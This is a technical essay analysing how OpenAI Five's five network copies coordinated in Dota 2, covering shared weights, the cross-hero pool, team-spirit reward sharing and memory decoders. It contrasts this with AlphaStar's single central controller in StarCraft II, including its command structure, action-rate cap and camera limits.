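Descriptions from 2018 made it easy to miss that OpenAI Five was five copies of one network. In its June post announcing the system, OpenAI (2018) called it a "team of five neural networks" with a separate LSTM for each hero. In *These five algorithms worked together to beat humans at a video game* (2018), the World Economic Forum wrote that the algorithms trained first as individuals, in one-against-one matches, and then as a team. OpenAI had built an earlier program for one-against-one games, but its post states that both that program and OpenAI Five started from random weights.

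The evidence that the heroes shared their weights is less direct for the June version. Chauhan (2018), in *OpenAI Five Dota 2 RL Agent Teardown*, treated the LSTMs as independent and asked whether the heroes shared any other weights. The size of the network suggests that they shared the LSTM as well. The June version's LSTM had 1,024 units, so the connections among those units had 4 × 1,024 × 1,024 weights. At the usual four bytes per weight, five separate LSTMs would need about 84 megabytes for these connections alone, but OpenAI gave the total size of the parameters as 58 megabytes.

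### Whether the heroes communicated

In the June 2018 post, OpenAI wrote that the system had no "explicit communication channel between the heroes' neural networks". The World Economic Forum reported that none of the algorithms could communicate with one another. MIT Technology Review's *A team of AI algorithms just crushed expert humans* stated more carefully that they did not communicate directly "except through game play".

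Agents can communicate a great deal through the game itself. In a blog post that June, Irpan wrote that he had expected the task to require some communication, perhaps by telling each agent what the others had just done. He then noticed that the agents could work out most of this from what they see. Teammates are always in view, so an agent can tell that a hero has moved when its position changes, and that it has cast a spell when it loses mana (the resource that spells consume) and that spell becomes temporarily unavailable.

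But the June post described the system as of 6 June, and OpenAI changed the network soon afterwards. The version that beat Team OG did have a direct connection between the copies, which Berner and colleagues describe in an appendix and call a "cross-hero pool". OpenAI's diagram dated 6 June 2018 shows no such connection, but the one dated 6 August 2018 has a step labelled "max-pool across Players". OpenAI released the second diagram with its report on a match against strong human players.

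| | June 2018 | August 2018 | April 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM units | 1,024 | 2,048 | 4,096 |
| Distances to other units | From all the heroes | From the controlled hero | From the controlled hero |
| Input describing the controlled hero | Not in the diagram | Yes | Yes |
| Pool across the five copies | Not in the diagram | First 512 of 2,048 values | First 25% of the vector |

OpenAI seems to have added the pool because the inputs changed (second row). In June, the inputs covered all the heroes, including who was attacking whom, so the copies had little information to share. By August, many inputs described the game from one hero's position, and each copy had some information that the others lacked. Berner and colleagues explain that the pool lets a copy respond to these differing inputs "if needed".

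Chauhan's analysis appeared on 28 August, three weeks after the new diagram, but still used the June one and summed up the design as "No comms, no central controller". The final system still had no central controller, but it did have communication between the copies.

### What the pool can carry

The pool acts on the vector that each copy has prepared for its LSTM. Call the vector of copy i xᵢ, and its k-th entry xᵢₖ. For every entry in the first quarter of the vector, the pool takes the largest of the five copies' values:

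mₖ = max(x₁ₖ, x₂ₖ, x₃ₖ, x₄ₖ, x₅ₖ)

All five LSTMs receive these maximum values. If the copies have 0.1, 0, 0.9, 0.2 and 0 in a shared entry, for example, each LSTM receives 0.9. The other three quarters of each vector go only to that copy's own LSTM.

A maximum does not show which copy supplied it. But each copy's vector depends partly on which hero it controls, so the network could learn to reserve an entry for a particular hero or event. For example, one entry might become large only when the copy controlling a healer has just chosen to heal. The programmers did not decide what the entries would mean, because the layer that produces them has learned weights. Berner and colleagues do not report what information, if any, the copies learned to share this way.

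The pool can pass on new information only from the inputs that differ between copies. A copy can work out many of these from the shared game state, so the most useful are probably each hero's previous action and the unit it is attacking. Knowing each other's targets helps the five heroes kill one enemy quickly. The pool may also pass on an action slightly before its effects are visible, because an action takes effect one step after the copy begins to compute it.

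The pool comes before the LSTM, so it cannot pass on a copy's memory. If one copy's hidden state contains a sign that an enemy is preparing an ambush, that information can reach the other copies only by changing what the first copy's hero does. In principle, copies could use actions as signals, like the step to the left that meant heads in the coin game, but Berner and colleagues do not report looking for such signals.

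Nor can the pool pass on the action that a copy is now picking. All the copies finish pooling before any of them samples an action. If hᵢ is the hidden state of copy i and m is the set of pooled values, the probability of a joint action is still a product:

π(a₁, …, a₅) = π(a₁ | x₁, m, h₁) × … × π(a₅ | x₅, m, h₅)

OpenAI Five uses independent-instance control with a little extra sharing of observations. The pooled observations would not help two heroes facing the narrow door for the first time decide who goes first, though each copy's description of the hero it controls would allow them to learn fixed roles.

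Whether the heroes "communicated" therefore depends on the version and on the meaning of the word. The June diagram supports OpenAI's statement about the June version. In the final version, the copies exchanged learned numbers at every decision, which most researchers would count as communication. The final system also does not quite fit the strict idea of decentralised execution, because each copy needed numbers from the other four before it could act.

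It is unclear how much this channel contributed. Berner and colleagues did not test the system without the inputs that differ between heroes, which they write may not be needed at all, and they report no test without the pool. The channel may well have contributed little, since the copies already shared nearly everything the team could see.

### The size of the choice

In the two games against Team OG, the average number of actions available to a hero ranged from 8,000 to 80,000, depending on the hero. A chess player has about 35 legal moves. If all five heroes had 8,000 actions each, the team would have 8,000⁵ joint actions, or about 3 × 10¹⁹. With 80,000 each, it would have about 3 × 10²⁴.

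As with smaller teams, a central controller need not list every combination of the heroes' actions, because it can pick each hero's action in turn. OpenAI Five already breaks up each hero's choice in a similar way. With 30 kinds of action, 4 delays, 189 targets and 81 grid points, there are 30 × 4 × 189 × 81 = 1,837,080 combinations, including many that make no sense. The network scores the four parts separately, which takes about 30 + 4 + 189 + 81 = 304 outputs instead of one for each combination. (The real number is somewhat different, partly because the network has separate outputs for rare actions such as teleporting.) Five heroes would need about 1,500 such outputs, which is tiny compared with the network's 159 million weights. The harder part for a central controller would probably have been learning how each hero's action should depend on the others.

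### Decisions made outside the five copies

Before a game of Dota 2, the teams take turns choosing their heroes, and a single program made these choices for OpenAI Five, rather than the five copies. It used an extra output of the network that estimates the chance of winning. There are 4,900,896 ways to form two teams of five from 17 heroes, few enough for OpenAI to compute the estimate for all of them in advance from the first moments of a game. At each turn, the program picked the hero that gave the highest estimate if the opponents then made the strongest possible choices. In the first game against Team OG, the estimate rose from 52.8% to 65.1% after the human team's first pick.

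The draft is fully centralized, because one decision-maker chooses a combination of heroes for the whole team. That decision-maker uses what the network learned in play, but the five copies do not draft as separate players.

Simple hand-written rules handled several other matters during the game:

- The courier is a unit that carries items from the shop to the heroes. Each team has only one, so five separate instances would have had to settle who could use it and when.
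- Heroes bought most items in a fixed order, and a separate rule kept them supplied with items that they use up, such as healing potions.
- Another rule decided which items a hero kept ready for use and which it stored in its backpack.
- Each hero improved its abilities in a fixed order.

One of the buying rules decided who would pay for items that benefit the whole team, such as wards, which reveal part of the map. Human teams usually leave these purchases to the players who will end the game with the least wealth. In OpenAI Five, each copy predicted from its LSTM where its hero would rank in wealth within the team, and the script used these predictions to choose the buyers, so the copies did not have to agree on the role among themselves. The rule also let information in one copy's memory affect its teammates, though only through purchases.

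Most of these rules were left over from the start of the project, when the network controlled only a few actions. OpenAI gradually gave it more. In December 2018, the network took over the decision to buy back a dead hero, which means paying gold to revive it immediately. When OpenAI first tried this change all at once, the copies used the action badly, and the team's strategy began to adapt to games in which everyone misused it. OpenAI then introduced the action in a growing share of the training games.

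Some of the remaining rules may not have been necessary. In an April 2019 Reddit Q&A, nadipity and other OpenAI developers said the network had learned to swap items with its backpack reasonably well, but no better than the script. They removed the learned version before the match against Team OG because training had become unstable. An experiment with learned item purchases had also given promising results, but they ran out of time to use it. The scripts are therefore weak evidence that independent instances could not have handled these decisions, but because of them, the victory over Team OG did not test whether the copies could share a courier or divide up ward purchases.

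### No comparison with a single controller

Berner and colleagues report no experiment in which one controller picks the actions of all five heroes, and none in which the heroes have separately trained networks. Their smaller experiments vary factors such as the amount and age of the data in each update, the reward and the size of the hero pool. They write that experiments were too large and expensive to investigate every design detail, and that they made some major design decisions for historical reasons or after only preliminary tests. OpenAI Five's success shows that five copies of one network can play at the level of world champions, but it doesn't show whether a central controller would have done better.

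There is some reason to expect the best possible central controller would have had only a small advantage. Dota 2 nearly meets two of the three conditions under which separate instances lose nothing, since teammates see almost the same things and, by the end of training, the heroes shared rewards equally. The third condition fails because human opponents can adapt, but this should matter less than it did for the two defenders because heroes can respond to one another several times a second.

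It is harder to say which arrangement would have learned better. A central controller could have learned combinations of actions directly and kept one memory instead of five that largely covered the same events. But OpenAI Five's shared network got experience from five heroes at every time step.

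## OpenAI Five: the shared reward and the teamwork it produced

Copies of one network can still compete with one another. If each copy learns only from the gold its own hero collects, two heroes attacking the same enemy will both try to land the killing blow, which brings extra gold. Gershgorn (2018), in *OpenAI built gaming bots that can work as a team*, reported that OpenAI's bots did steal kills from each other when each was rewarded for its own success. OpenAI responded by giving every hero a share of its teammates' rewards, and set the size of that share with a single number it named team spirit.

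### How the heroes shared rewards

Write ρᵢ for the reward that hero i earns itself and ρ̄ for the average over the five heroes. With team spirit τ, a number from 0 to 1, the copy controlling hero i learns from

rᵢ = (1 − τ)ρᵢ + τρ̄

Suppose one hero gains 200 gold and its four teammates gain none. Each unit of gold earns a reward of 0.006, so the hero's own reward is 1.2 and the team average is 0.24. At τ = 0.3, the hero receives 0.7 × 1.2 + 0.3 × 0.24 = 0.912, and each teammate receives 0.3 × 0.24 = 0.072. The team's total reward is 1.2 for any value of τ.

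| Team spirit | Hero that gained the gold | Each teammate | Gain to a teammate that repays a sacrifice of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 0 | No gain is enough |
| 0.3 | 0.912 | 0.072 | 12.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.72 | 0.12 | 6 |
| 0.8 | 0.432 | 0.192 | 2.25 |
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 1 |

The last column follows from the same formula. If a hero gives up 1 unit of its own reward so that a teammate gains b units, the hero loses 1 − 0.8τ and gets back 0.2τb, so it gains overall when b is greater than 5/τ − 4. At τ = 0.3, almost no sacrifice benefits the hero, while at τ = 1, any sacrifice that raises the team's total reward does. This calculation covers only the immediate exchange. A rescued teammate may help win the game ten minutes later, so heroes could also learn to help each other at lower values of τ.

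The gold reward is an example of reward shaping, which means rewarding intermediate results as well as the final one. A game involves about 20,000 decisions per hero and has only one winner, so a reward for winning alone says little about any single decision. OpenAI's developers therefore drew up a list of results that players generally consider good or bad. Berner and colleagues give the full list, which includes these:

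| Event | Reward | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 | Every hero |
| Destroying an enemy tower, shrine or barracks | 2.25 to 6 | Every hero |
| Losing the team's courier | −2 | Every hero |
| Dying | −1 | The hero that died |
| Gaining 100 gold | 0.6 | The hero that gained it |
| Gaining 100 experience points | 0.2 | The hero that gained them |

Every hero receives the first three rewards in full whatever the team spirit, so the heroes have some common interests even at τ = 0. But the list contains no reward for rescuing a teammate, attacking the same target or arriving at a fight together. If the heroes do these things, the behaviour is emergent, meaning it arose in training without anyone programming or specifically rewarding it.

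OpenAI also subtracted the enemy team's average reward from each hero's reward, so that the two teams could not both gain by, for example, leaving each other alone to collect gold. It shrank all rewards except the one for winning as the game went on, multiplying them by 0.6 every ten minutes. Heroes grow so powerful that most of the reward would otherwise come from the last part of a game, and the network would learn little about the opening. A gain of 200 gold is worth 1.2 at the start of a game and 1.2 × 0.6³, or about 0.26, after half an hour.

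### Individual rewards first

Setting τ to 1 from the beginning makes credit assignment difficult, even though OpenAI wanted heroes that would play for the team. When the reward is fully shared, a hero that did nothing useful also receives it, and training then makes doing nothing slightly more likely.

As a rough approximation, suppose the five heroes' own rewards fluctuate independently and by the same amount. At τ = 1, the part of a hero's reward that comes from its teammates fluctuates twice as much as the part it earned itself. At τ = 0.3, it fluctuates only 0.16 times as much. Real rewards are not independent, since heroes often win and lose fights together, but the teammates' share of the fluctuation still grows with τ. This noise averages out over enough games, so a shared reward slows learning but does not prevent it. The slowdown is greatest early on, when the heroes still have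 to learn skills like hitting an enemy or retreating, for which their own results are the best guide.

Berner and colleagues tested this with small training runs that differed only in team spirit. They measured skill with TrueSkill, which rates random play at 0 and where a gap of about 8.3 points means the stronger side wins 80% of the time. Their hand-written bot, which beats beginners but not amateurs, rates about 105, and the network that beat Team OG rates 254. At the very start of training, runs with a team spirit of 0 improved fastest. Runs with 0.3 and 0.5 soon overtook them, and those with 0.5 reached ratings of 150 and 175 fastest.

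The test stopped there, far below professional level. Berner and colleagues expect 1.0 to be best late in training because it matches the team's actual goal, but they did not test this hypothesis. The runs also measured how well the team played, not how much the heroes cooperated.

OpenAI raised team spirit from 0 to 1 over the course of training in the June 2018 version, and from 0.3 to 1 in the version that beat Team OG. After that match, OpenAI trained a second network, called Rerun, from scratch with the final code. Rerun started at 0.3 and moved to 0.8 after about two weeks. OpenAI planned to go on to 1 but ended the run first because Rerun was already winning over 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five. This shows that a team can play at this level without sharing its rewards completely. But Rerun also had the final network and game rules from the start, while OpenAI Five had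 to adapt to about twenty changes, so the result isn't evidence that 0.8 is better than 1.

Rerun had one problem that may be connected with team spirit. Its heroes' skill declined once they began to use the Divine Rapier, a powerful item that drops when its owner dies and that any ally or enemy can then pick up. Their skill improved again in a run without the item. The original training run did not have this problem, and Berner and colleagues suspect that this is because they added the item only after OpenAI Five's team spirit had reached 1. An item that changes hands makes individual rewards more erratic, but who holds it matters less when teammates share all rewards equally.

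### From one group of five to a whole map

Dota 2's map has three lanes, the paths along which creeps walk towards the enemy base. Human teams usually spread out early to collect gold and experience from all three. At one stage of training, OpenAI's five heroes instead moved along a single lane as a group and fought whoever came. This worked in the short term, because five heroes together beat one or two, but the team missed the gold and experience in the other lanes.

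Training can get stuck in such a strategy. A single hero that leaves the group gives up its share of the next fight and may die, so each small change looks like a mistake even though the larger change of several heroes spreading out would help. The agents in the climbing game had the same trouble moving from a payoff of 7 to one of 11.

OpenAI responded by assigning every hero at random to some of the lanes in each training game. Until a randomly chosen time in the game, it subtracted 0.15 from the reward for every second a hero spent elsewhere, so seven seconds in the wrong lane reduced the reward more than dying did. But when Berner and colleagues later compared training with and without lane assignments, they found little benefit, perhaps because the heroes learned to spread out anyway.

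OpenAI Five long preferred large fights to gathering resources. It won in under 20 minutes if it gained an early lead, and otherwise tended to lose slowly. OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018) attributes part of this aggression to a rule, in force until August 2018, that gave each hero its own invulnerable courier. These couriers brought a constant supply of healing items, so heroes could keep attacking when they would normally have had to retreat.

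The way the bots divided gold also changed. Human teams usually give most resources to the heroes that benefit most from them, leaving less for the others, called supports. In June 2018, OpenAI observed its bots giving supports a lot of gold and experience early in the game, which brought the team to full strength sooner. Later versions concentrated resources on the strongest heroes, as people do. When team spirit is 1, gold earns the team the same reward whichever hero collects it, so a preference for one hero must come from what the gold leads to, such as won fights and destroyed buildings.

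The final version played much like a human team, but its heroes crossed the map far more often than human players, who tend to stay in their part of the map and change places occasionally. They were also more willing to attack when low on health, and to use up items and powerful spells that people would save. The professional commentator Blitz, who played against the June 2018 version, compared the bots to "five selfless players that know a good general strategy".

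### Predicting an attack from one hero's memory

When all five heroes converge on a tower, they may have been heading for it for a minute, or each may have reacted to the same opportunity. OpenAI tried to distinguish the two cases by examining the five copies' memories.

Raiman, Zhang and Wolski (2019), in *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five*, trained small networks, called decoders, to predict future events from the hidden state of a copy's LSTM. One decoder estimates whether the copy's hero will soon help destroy a particular enemy building. Its target is 1 just before the event and lower at earlier times, about 0.78 at 30 seconds before and 0.47 at 90 seconds before. If the event never happens, the target is 0. Training the decoders did not change the weights that determine the copy's actions, so their predictions could draw only on information already in the hidden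 state.

The decoders often predicted attacks 30 to 90 seconds ahead. In the first game against Team OG, they predicted an attack on the towers in the middle of the map 55 seconds before the team was about to attack. By then they also predicted an attack on towers inside the enemy base, which the team attacked 29 seconds later. Hidden states from later in training allowed earlier predictions.

Predictions also changed with events. In the second game, they pointed to a tower in OG's base until an enemy hero came to defend it, and then dropped. In the first, two heroes attacked a tower and the prediction for both rose, but it fell back to zero when OG's heroes chased them off. (Creeps destroyed the tower half a minute later.)

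Berner and colleagues compared the five heroes' predictions for each building in that game. For several buildings, the predictions had all five heroes joining the attack, and all five did. For a few others, the predictions for one or two heroes stayed low, and the replay shows those heroes busy elsewhere. Each copy's memory therefore held information about its own hero's part in the team's upcoming attack.

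It is harder to say whether this amounts to a shared plan. Each decoder reads one copy's memory, and no copy can read another's. Five copies with the same weights and nearly the same inputs would probably agree about which tower is likely to fall next, even without coordinating.

A correct prediction also does not prove that the copy had a plan of its own. Other decoders predicted the enemy's attacks from the same memories, and a copy cannot plan the enemy's attacks. A memory that records where everyone is and which side is stronger may be enough to predict both these attacks and the team's own movements. Raiman and colleagues report no comparison with decoders that read only the current observation, which would show how much the memory adds. A stronger test would be to alter the part of the memory that a decoder relies on and see whether the hero goes somewhere else. The evidence supports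 the more modest conclusion that the team's movements could be predicted from the copies' memories well before they happened, and that predictions from different copies mostly agreed.

### Results against human teams

Berner and colleagues list the matches against strong teams:

| Date | Opponent | Games won | Games lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 August 2018 | Commentators and former professionals | 2 | 1 |
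| 9 August 2018 | Team Secret (private) | 1 | 2 |
| 22–23 August 2018 | paiN Gaming, then a team of Chinese stars | 0 | 2 |
| October 2018 | Team Lithium (private) | 3 | 0 |
| January 2019 | SG Esports (private) | 4 | 0 |
| February 2019 | Alliance (private) | 3 | 0 |
| 13 April 2019 | Team OG | 2 | 0 |

The loss on 5 August is weak evidence about teamwork because the audience had deliberately picked bad heroes for the bots. OpenAI reported that the network estimated its chance of winning at 2.9% before the game began. The two losses later that month, at the annual world championship, were more informative. The bots had a good chance of winning for the first 20 to 35 minutes of each game, and paiN Gaming then beat them with what OpenAI called high-level strategic pushes. OpenAI had switched the bots to a single shared courier only six days earlier but did not blame the change for the defeats.

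OpenAI Five beat OG in two games, which lasted 38 and 21 minutes. OG had won the world championship the previous August, but Irpan (2019) pointed out in *OpenAI Finals* that one ranking now placed it eleventh. Irpan did not think this mattered much, given OpenAI Five's earlier wins over other professional teams. OG's N0tail said after the match that his team would win at least one game in five, and would win very reliably if it could play fifty.

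OG never got its fifty games, but the public got a chance to look for weaknesses. From 18 to 21 April 2019, anyone could play against OpenAI Five online, in an event called Arena. The bots won 7,215 of 7,257 games, or 99.4%. In 3,140 of those wins, the human team had abandoned the game, sometimes straight after the heroes were chosen. OpenAI counted these as wins because people often quit when they are losing, though a few may have had technical problems. Leaving out the abandoned games gives 4,075 wins and 42 losses, or 99.0%. (GamesBeat's *OpenAI's Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches* mixed the two counts, giving 4,075 wins with the higher percentage.)

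Twenty-nine teams beat the bots at least once, and one won ten games in a row. According to ONE Esports' *OpenAI's bots trounced humans 7215 to 42 in Dota 2*, that team consistently used split-pushing, in which players attack along separate lanes and avoid a single large fight. Against this strategy, a team that is strongest when it fights together has to split up or lose buildings in one place while it defends another. WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena* noted that OpenAI had switched off learning, so the bots could not adjust between games. Ten wins by one team are weak evidence, but they suggest that the bots were worse at dividing up work across the map than at fighting side by side.

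### Humans on the bots' team

OpenAI Five had trained only with copies of itself, but OpenAI could let people play some of the heroes and leave the rest to the network. It had tried this by June 2018, when OpenAI's Greg Brockman told MIT Technology Review that a person who had taken the place of one bot felt "very well supported".

At the event with OG, OpenAI held a public game between two teams, each made up of two commentators and three bots. Sheever and Blitz played on one side, and Capitalist and ODPixel on the other. Sheever said afterwards that a bot playing the hero Viper had given its life for hers, and that human teammates did not often show such trust. OpenAI (2019) wrote that it had considered a game like this the previous August but had assumed the bots would need special training for it. OpenAI gave them none and was surprised by how well they played.

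Raiman and colleagues write that the bots could communicate parts of their plans to their human teammates, and suggest predictions like the decoders' as a shared interface. People therefore had information that players in an ordinary game would not have, and could use it to adapt to the bots. OpenAI does not explain what happened to the cross-hero pool, which connected the copies, when people controlled some of the heroes.

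Arena also offered mixed teams of humans and bots, which were more popular than playing against the bots. Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019) reports 35,466 cooperative games. That would be enough for a good study of how the bots performed with unfamiliar partners, but the published results include only the numbers of games and players and comments from people who enjoyed them. OpenAI reported no comparison of mixed teams with all-bot or all-human teams.

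The comments do show that the bots' teamwork didn't collapse when a teammate had different habits, so it can't have relied entirely on private conventions. But they don't show how much the teamwork suffered. A person may feel well supported by a bot that heals and defends them even if the team coordinates worse than five copies of the bot would. Dota 2 also makes it fairly easy to play with unfamiliar teammates, because attacking the same enemy as a teammate is a good idea whoever the teammate is. Unfamiliar partners cause much more trouble in games that depend more on arbitrary conventions, such as Hanabi.

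### Where the teamwork came from

OpenAI most often attributed the bots' teamwork to team spirit. Brooke Chan, an engineer on the project, told Gershgorn that as OpenAI raised team spirit, the bots began to save one another and fight as a team. This fits the formula, but OpenAI observed it during development, when the bots were also getting better at everything else. Several other features of the system could also have contributed.

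If the June version was built as the size of its network suggests, the bots that stole each other's kills also shared weights, so shared weights alone were not enough to produce teamwork. They probably helped once the rewards were aligned. When one copy's calculations favour an attack, the other four copies' calculations are likely to favour it too, so the heroes can arrive together without a signal. OpenAI could have tested how much this mattered by putting heroes controlled by OpenAI Five on the same team as heroes controlled by Rerun, a network from a different training run. Berner and colleagues report only games in which the two were opponents.

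The heroes can learn some teamwork from a common goal alone, without shaped rewards for gold or towers. In a small experiment, Berner and colleagues rewarded them only for winning or losing. All five heroes win or lose together, so this reward was fully shared from the start. The heroes learned much more slowly, but reached a TrueSkill rating of 155, well above the hand-written bot. They seemed weak in the opening but had learned to coordinate fights towards the end of the game. It is unknown whether heroes trained this way would reach professional level.

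A hero may also help its teammates because it will benefit later. OpenAI gradually trained the network to consider rewards further in the future, extending the time horizon from one minute to 14. In a separate test, a skilled network beat its earlier version more often after further training with a horizon of 6 to 12 minutes than when the horizon stayed at three minutes. Over such periods, a hero gains more from a living teammate than from a stolen kill, even if only its own reward counts. Berner and colleagues did not examine whether the longer horizon changed how much the heroes cooperated.

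The bots' coordination may well also owe a good deal to an advantage over human teams in how they received information. Each copy received everything its team could see at every step, whereas a human player has to move the view around and click on units to check them. Five people with access to the same information will often be looking at different parts of it, and a hero can only help a teammate if its controller notices the trouble. The Register (2019) wrote that OpenAI's system could see the whole map, which is misleading, because the fog of war hid the same areas from the bots as from people. OpenAI never limited the copies to the part of the map that a person would have on screen, so the size of the advantage is unknown.

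Fast reactions also matter for teamwork, because five heroes that respond at once can kill an enemy before it escapes. According to a comment in PC Gamer's *How the OpenAI Five tore apart a team of Dota 2 pros*, about the match on 5 August 2018, nobody could beat the bots on speed and precision. However, OpenAI had already slowed their reactions from 80 to 200 milliseconds before that match. It saw no sign that this changed how they played and concluded that their strength came more from coordination than from reflexes, but it published no measurements to support this. The final version's reaction time averaged 217 milliseconds, a little faster than the roughly 250 typical of people in simple laboratory tests, and unlike people it never slowed down under pressure.

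OpenAI attributed the April 2019 victory over OG to eight times as much training computation as the August 2018 version had received. It reported that the April version won 99.9% of its games against the August one, though the games used the April rules, which the older network had not trained on. The network's memory had also doubled in size, and the network now made a few more of the decisions that scripts had previously handled. More training explains why the team became stronger, but it would have improved each hero's individual play as well as the teamwork, and the win rates don't show how much each improved. Both versions picked the five heroes' actions separately, so the defeats in August are not evidence that the team needed a central controller.

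## AlphaStar: one controller for a whole army

In StarCraft II, one human player normally commands an entire side. The player starts with a few workers, gathers resources, constructs buildings and trains an army, and may end up with hundreds of units. A player who loses every building loses the game. As in Dota 2, fog of war limits what the player can see. DeepMind's AlphaStar took the human player's place. In each game, a single neural network with a single memory commanded every unit and building on its side, which makes AlphaStar the clearest large-scale example of a central controller.

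### Two meanings of "multi-agent"

In the title of the AlphaStar paper, *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019), "multi-agent" refers to the league, a pool of rival players that AlphaStar trained against. The word could also suggest one agent per unit. In *StarCraft II*, Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues (2017) had pointed out that the game is multi-agent in both senses, since rival players compete with each other and the hundreds of units under each player have to work together.

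DeepMind built the league because StarCraft strategies can beat one another in a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors. An agent that practises only against its latest self may forget how to beat older strategies. The league trained twelve agents, including three main agents, one for each of the game's races (playable factions with their own units). The other nine were exploiters, which looked for weaknesses in the main agents or in the whole league. Including saved copies of these agents, the league had almost 900 players. Each commanded a whole army and played against the others, never alongside them as a teammate.

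### One command, chosen in parts

At each step, AlphaStar's network receives a list of up to 512 units and buildings, with details such as their positions, health and current orders. It also receives a coarse map and figures such as the resources available. It then issues one command, which has several parts.

| Part | What the network chooses | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Action type | One of several hundred, such as move, attack or build | Attack |
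| Delay | How many game steps of 45 milliseconds to wait before observing again | 8 steps, or 0.36 seconds |
| Queue and repeat | Whether the order waits for earlier ones to finish, and whether to issue it several times | Start now, issue once |
| Selected units | Any group of its own units | Twelve soldiers |
| Target | A unit, or a point on a 256-by-256 grid | An enemy tower |

AlphaStar can choose from about 10²⁶ possible commands at a typical step, largely because it can group units in so many ways. An army of 50 units contains 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, different groups. Sending any of these groups to any of the 65,536 grid points gives about 7 × 10¹⁹ move commands alone.

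AlphaStar avoids listing them by choosing the parts one after another, using the same chain rule that lets a central controller pick a team's actions in turn. If s stands for everything the network has observed, the probability of a command is roughly

π(type | s) × π(delay | s, type) × π(units | s, type, delay) × π(target | s, type, delay, units)

with further factors for the queue and repeat choices. In principle the parts could come in any order, but Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues note that some orders are more natural, since where to click depends on what the click is for.

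Their own first agents, in 2017, simplified the task by choosing all the parts of a command independently. The probability of a command was the product of the probabilities of its parts, like the joint action of independent instances, so an agent could combine an action type with a target that made sense only for another type. These agents never won a full game, even against the easiest built-in opponent. But they also learned without human examples, so choosing the parts independently may not have been the main problem.

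AlphaStar uses a pointer network to select groups of units. An ordinary output layer has a fixed number of outputs, but the list of units in StarCraft changes as units die and new ones appear. A pointer network scores each entry in its input list and picks one according to the scores. After each pick, it scores the list again, taking into account the units already chosen. Selecting all 50 units in the example takes 50 picks and at most 50 × 50 = 2,500 scores. *AlphaStar Unplugged* (Mathieu, Ozair and colleagues, 2023) describes an improved version of the network that makes 64 picks in a row.

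Each pick depends on the earlier ones, so the network can learn to choose units that belong together, such as soldiers standing near one another, or just enough soldiers to destroy a tower. Fifty separate instances that each decided at random whether to join the attack could not control the group's size as precisely.

### What one controller gains

One command can send twelve soldiers in the same direction at the same moment. The soldiers don't need conventions or messages to coordinate, so the problem of the two robots at the narrow door does not arise. The same network decides when to attack, which units to train and how much to spend on them, so the economy and the army can follow one plan.

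AlphaStar also keeps the history of its whole side in a single memory. In an online Q&A, DeepMind's Oriol Vinyals said that AlphaStar's LSTM tracks every command the agent has issued and every place it has looked.

The memory's contribution to AlphaStar's strength is less clear. Mathieu and colleagues trained similar controllers solely to imitate human players and tested them against the strongest built-in opponent that does not cheat. Controllers with no memory won 84% of their games, compared with 70% for those with an LSTM. Controllers with a transformer-based memory won 89%, but only with twice as much training. A controller without memory still receives an up-to-date list of its own units at every step, so it has less to remember than a human player would.

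Central control also simplifies the reward. AlphaStar received 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, plus smaller rewards in some training games for following human strategies. Unlike OpenAI, which used team spirit to divide rewards, DeepMind did not have to decide how to split them among the units. The network still had to learn which of its thousands of commands had led to the win.

### What a limited rate of commands costs

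DeepMind capped AlphaStar at 22 commands in any five seconds, or 4.4 per second. At that rate, giving 66 units an order each takes 15 seconds. The usual pace was slower, because AlphaStar waited 370 milliseconds on average between observations. It had to choose each wait in advance, so it could react late if something unexpected happened during it. At this pace, most of the army goes without new orders most of the time. Units without a new order continue with their last one and normally shoot at enemies within range.

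AlphaStar is therefore more restricted than the central controller in the small solvable games, which picks an action for every character at every step. One AlphaStar command gives one order to one group. AlphaStar needs two commands to send half the army left and half right, and at its average pace the second half sets off about a third of a second after the first. Separate instances could start both halves at once. The argument that the best central controller is never worse than the best independent instances holds only if the controller can output any joint action, so it does not apply to AlphaStar.

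DeepMind chose the cap on AlphaStar's action rate with advice from professional players, to make matches against people fair. Central control does not require such a cap. DeepMind's January 2019 post *AlphaStar* noted that most existing StarCraft programs controlled each unit independently and made thousands or tens of thousands of actions per minute. Good human players make a few hundred. A central controller could also issue thousands of commands per minute if the rules allowed it.

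Vinyals and colleagues tested how much the cap mattered by training agents with different caps in a simplified setting with one map and one race. They rated the agents on a scale where a gap of 400 points means the stronger side wins about 84% of the time. An agent that could not act rated 0, and one with the normal cap rated 1,540. Tightening the cap lowered the rating, but so did doubling or removing it. The agents trained with these changes rated between 1,145 and 1,536.

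Raising the cap on commands did not help AlphaStar, which suggests that a shortage of commands was not its main weakness. Vinyals and colleagues suggest that the agents with more commands may have focused on perfecting small fights and learned a narrower range of strategies. All the agents had the same amount of training, so the extra commands might have helped if training had continued. The test used one controller throughout, so it does not show how separate instances would have done.

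### The camera

A human player sees only part of the map in detail and has to move the camera to see the rest. The final AlphaStar had a similar restriction. It could list and select its own units anywhere, but for enemy units outside the camera's view it received little more than their owner and position. It could place new buildings only within the view, and every camera movement used one of its 22 commands.

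The camera restriction made play harder. In a test, networks that had only imitated human games beat the built-in "Elite" opponent 96% of the time without the camera and 87% with it. Dario "TLO" Wünsch, a professional player who advised DeepMind and is an author of the paper, noticed the effect in his own games. He said that when he did several things at once, AlphaStar "doesn't always catch everything at the same time".

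A team of independent instances might well cope better with such attacks, because each instance could watch its own part of the map. But this advantage would come from having several views at once, which the camera rule was meant to prevent. A fair comparison would have to limit how much the team could see in total.

### Results against human players

In December 2018, an early AlphaStar beat two professionals, Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, 5–0 each. Wünsch was not playing his usual race. This version of AlphaStar had no camera and a looser cap on its actions, and it played one race on one map. A prototype that used a camera and had trained for only seven days then lost a single game to Komincz.

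The final version played anonymously on the game's official online service in 2019, with the camera and the stricter cap. Each race had its own network, and only one network played in any game. Their ratings were 6,275 for Protoss, 6,048 for Terran and 5,835 for Zerg. All three were at Grandmaster level, the highest league, and above 99.8% of the roughly 90,000 ranked players on the European server.

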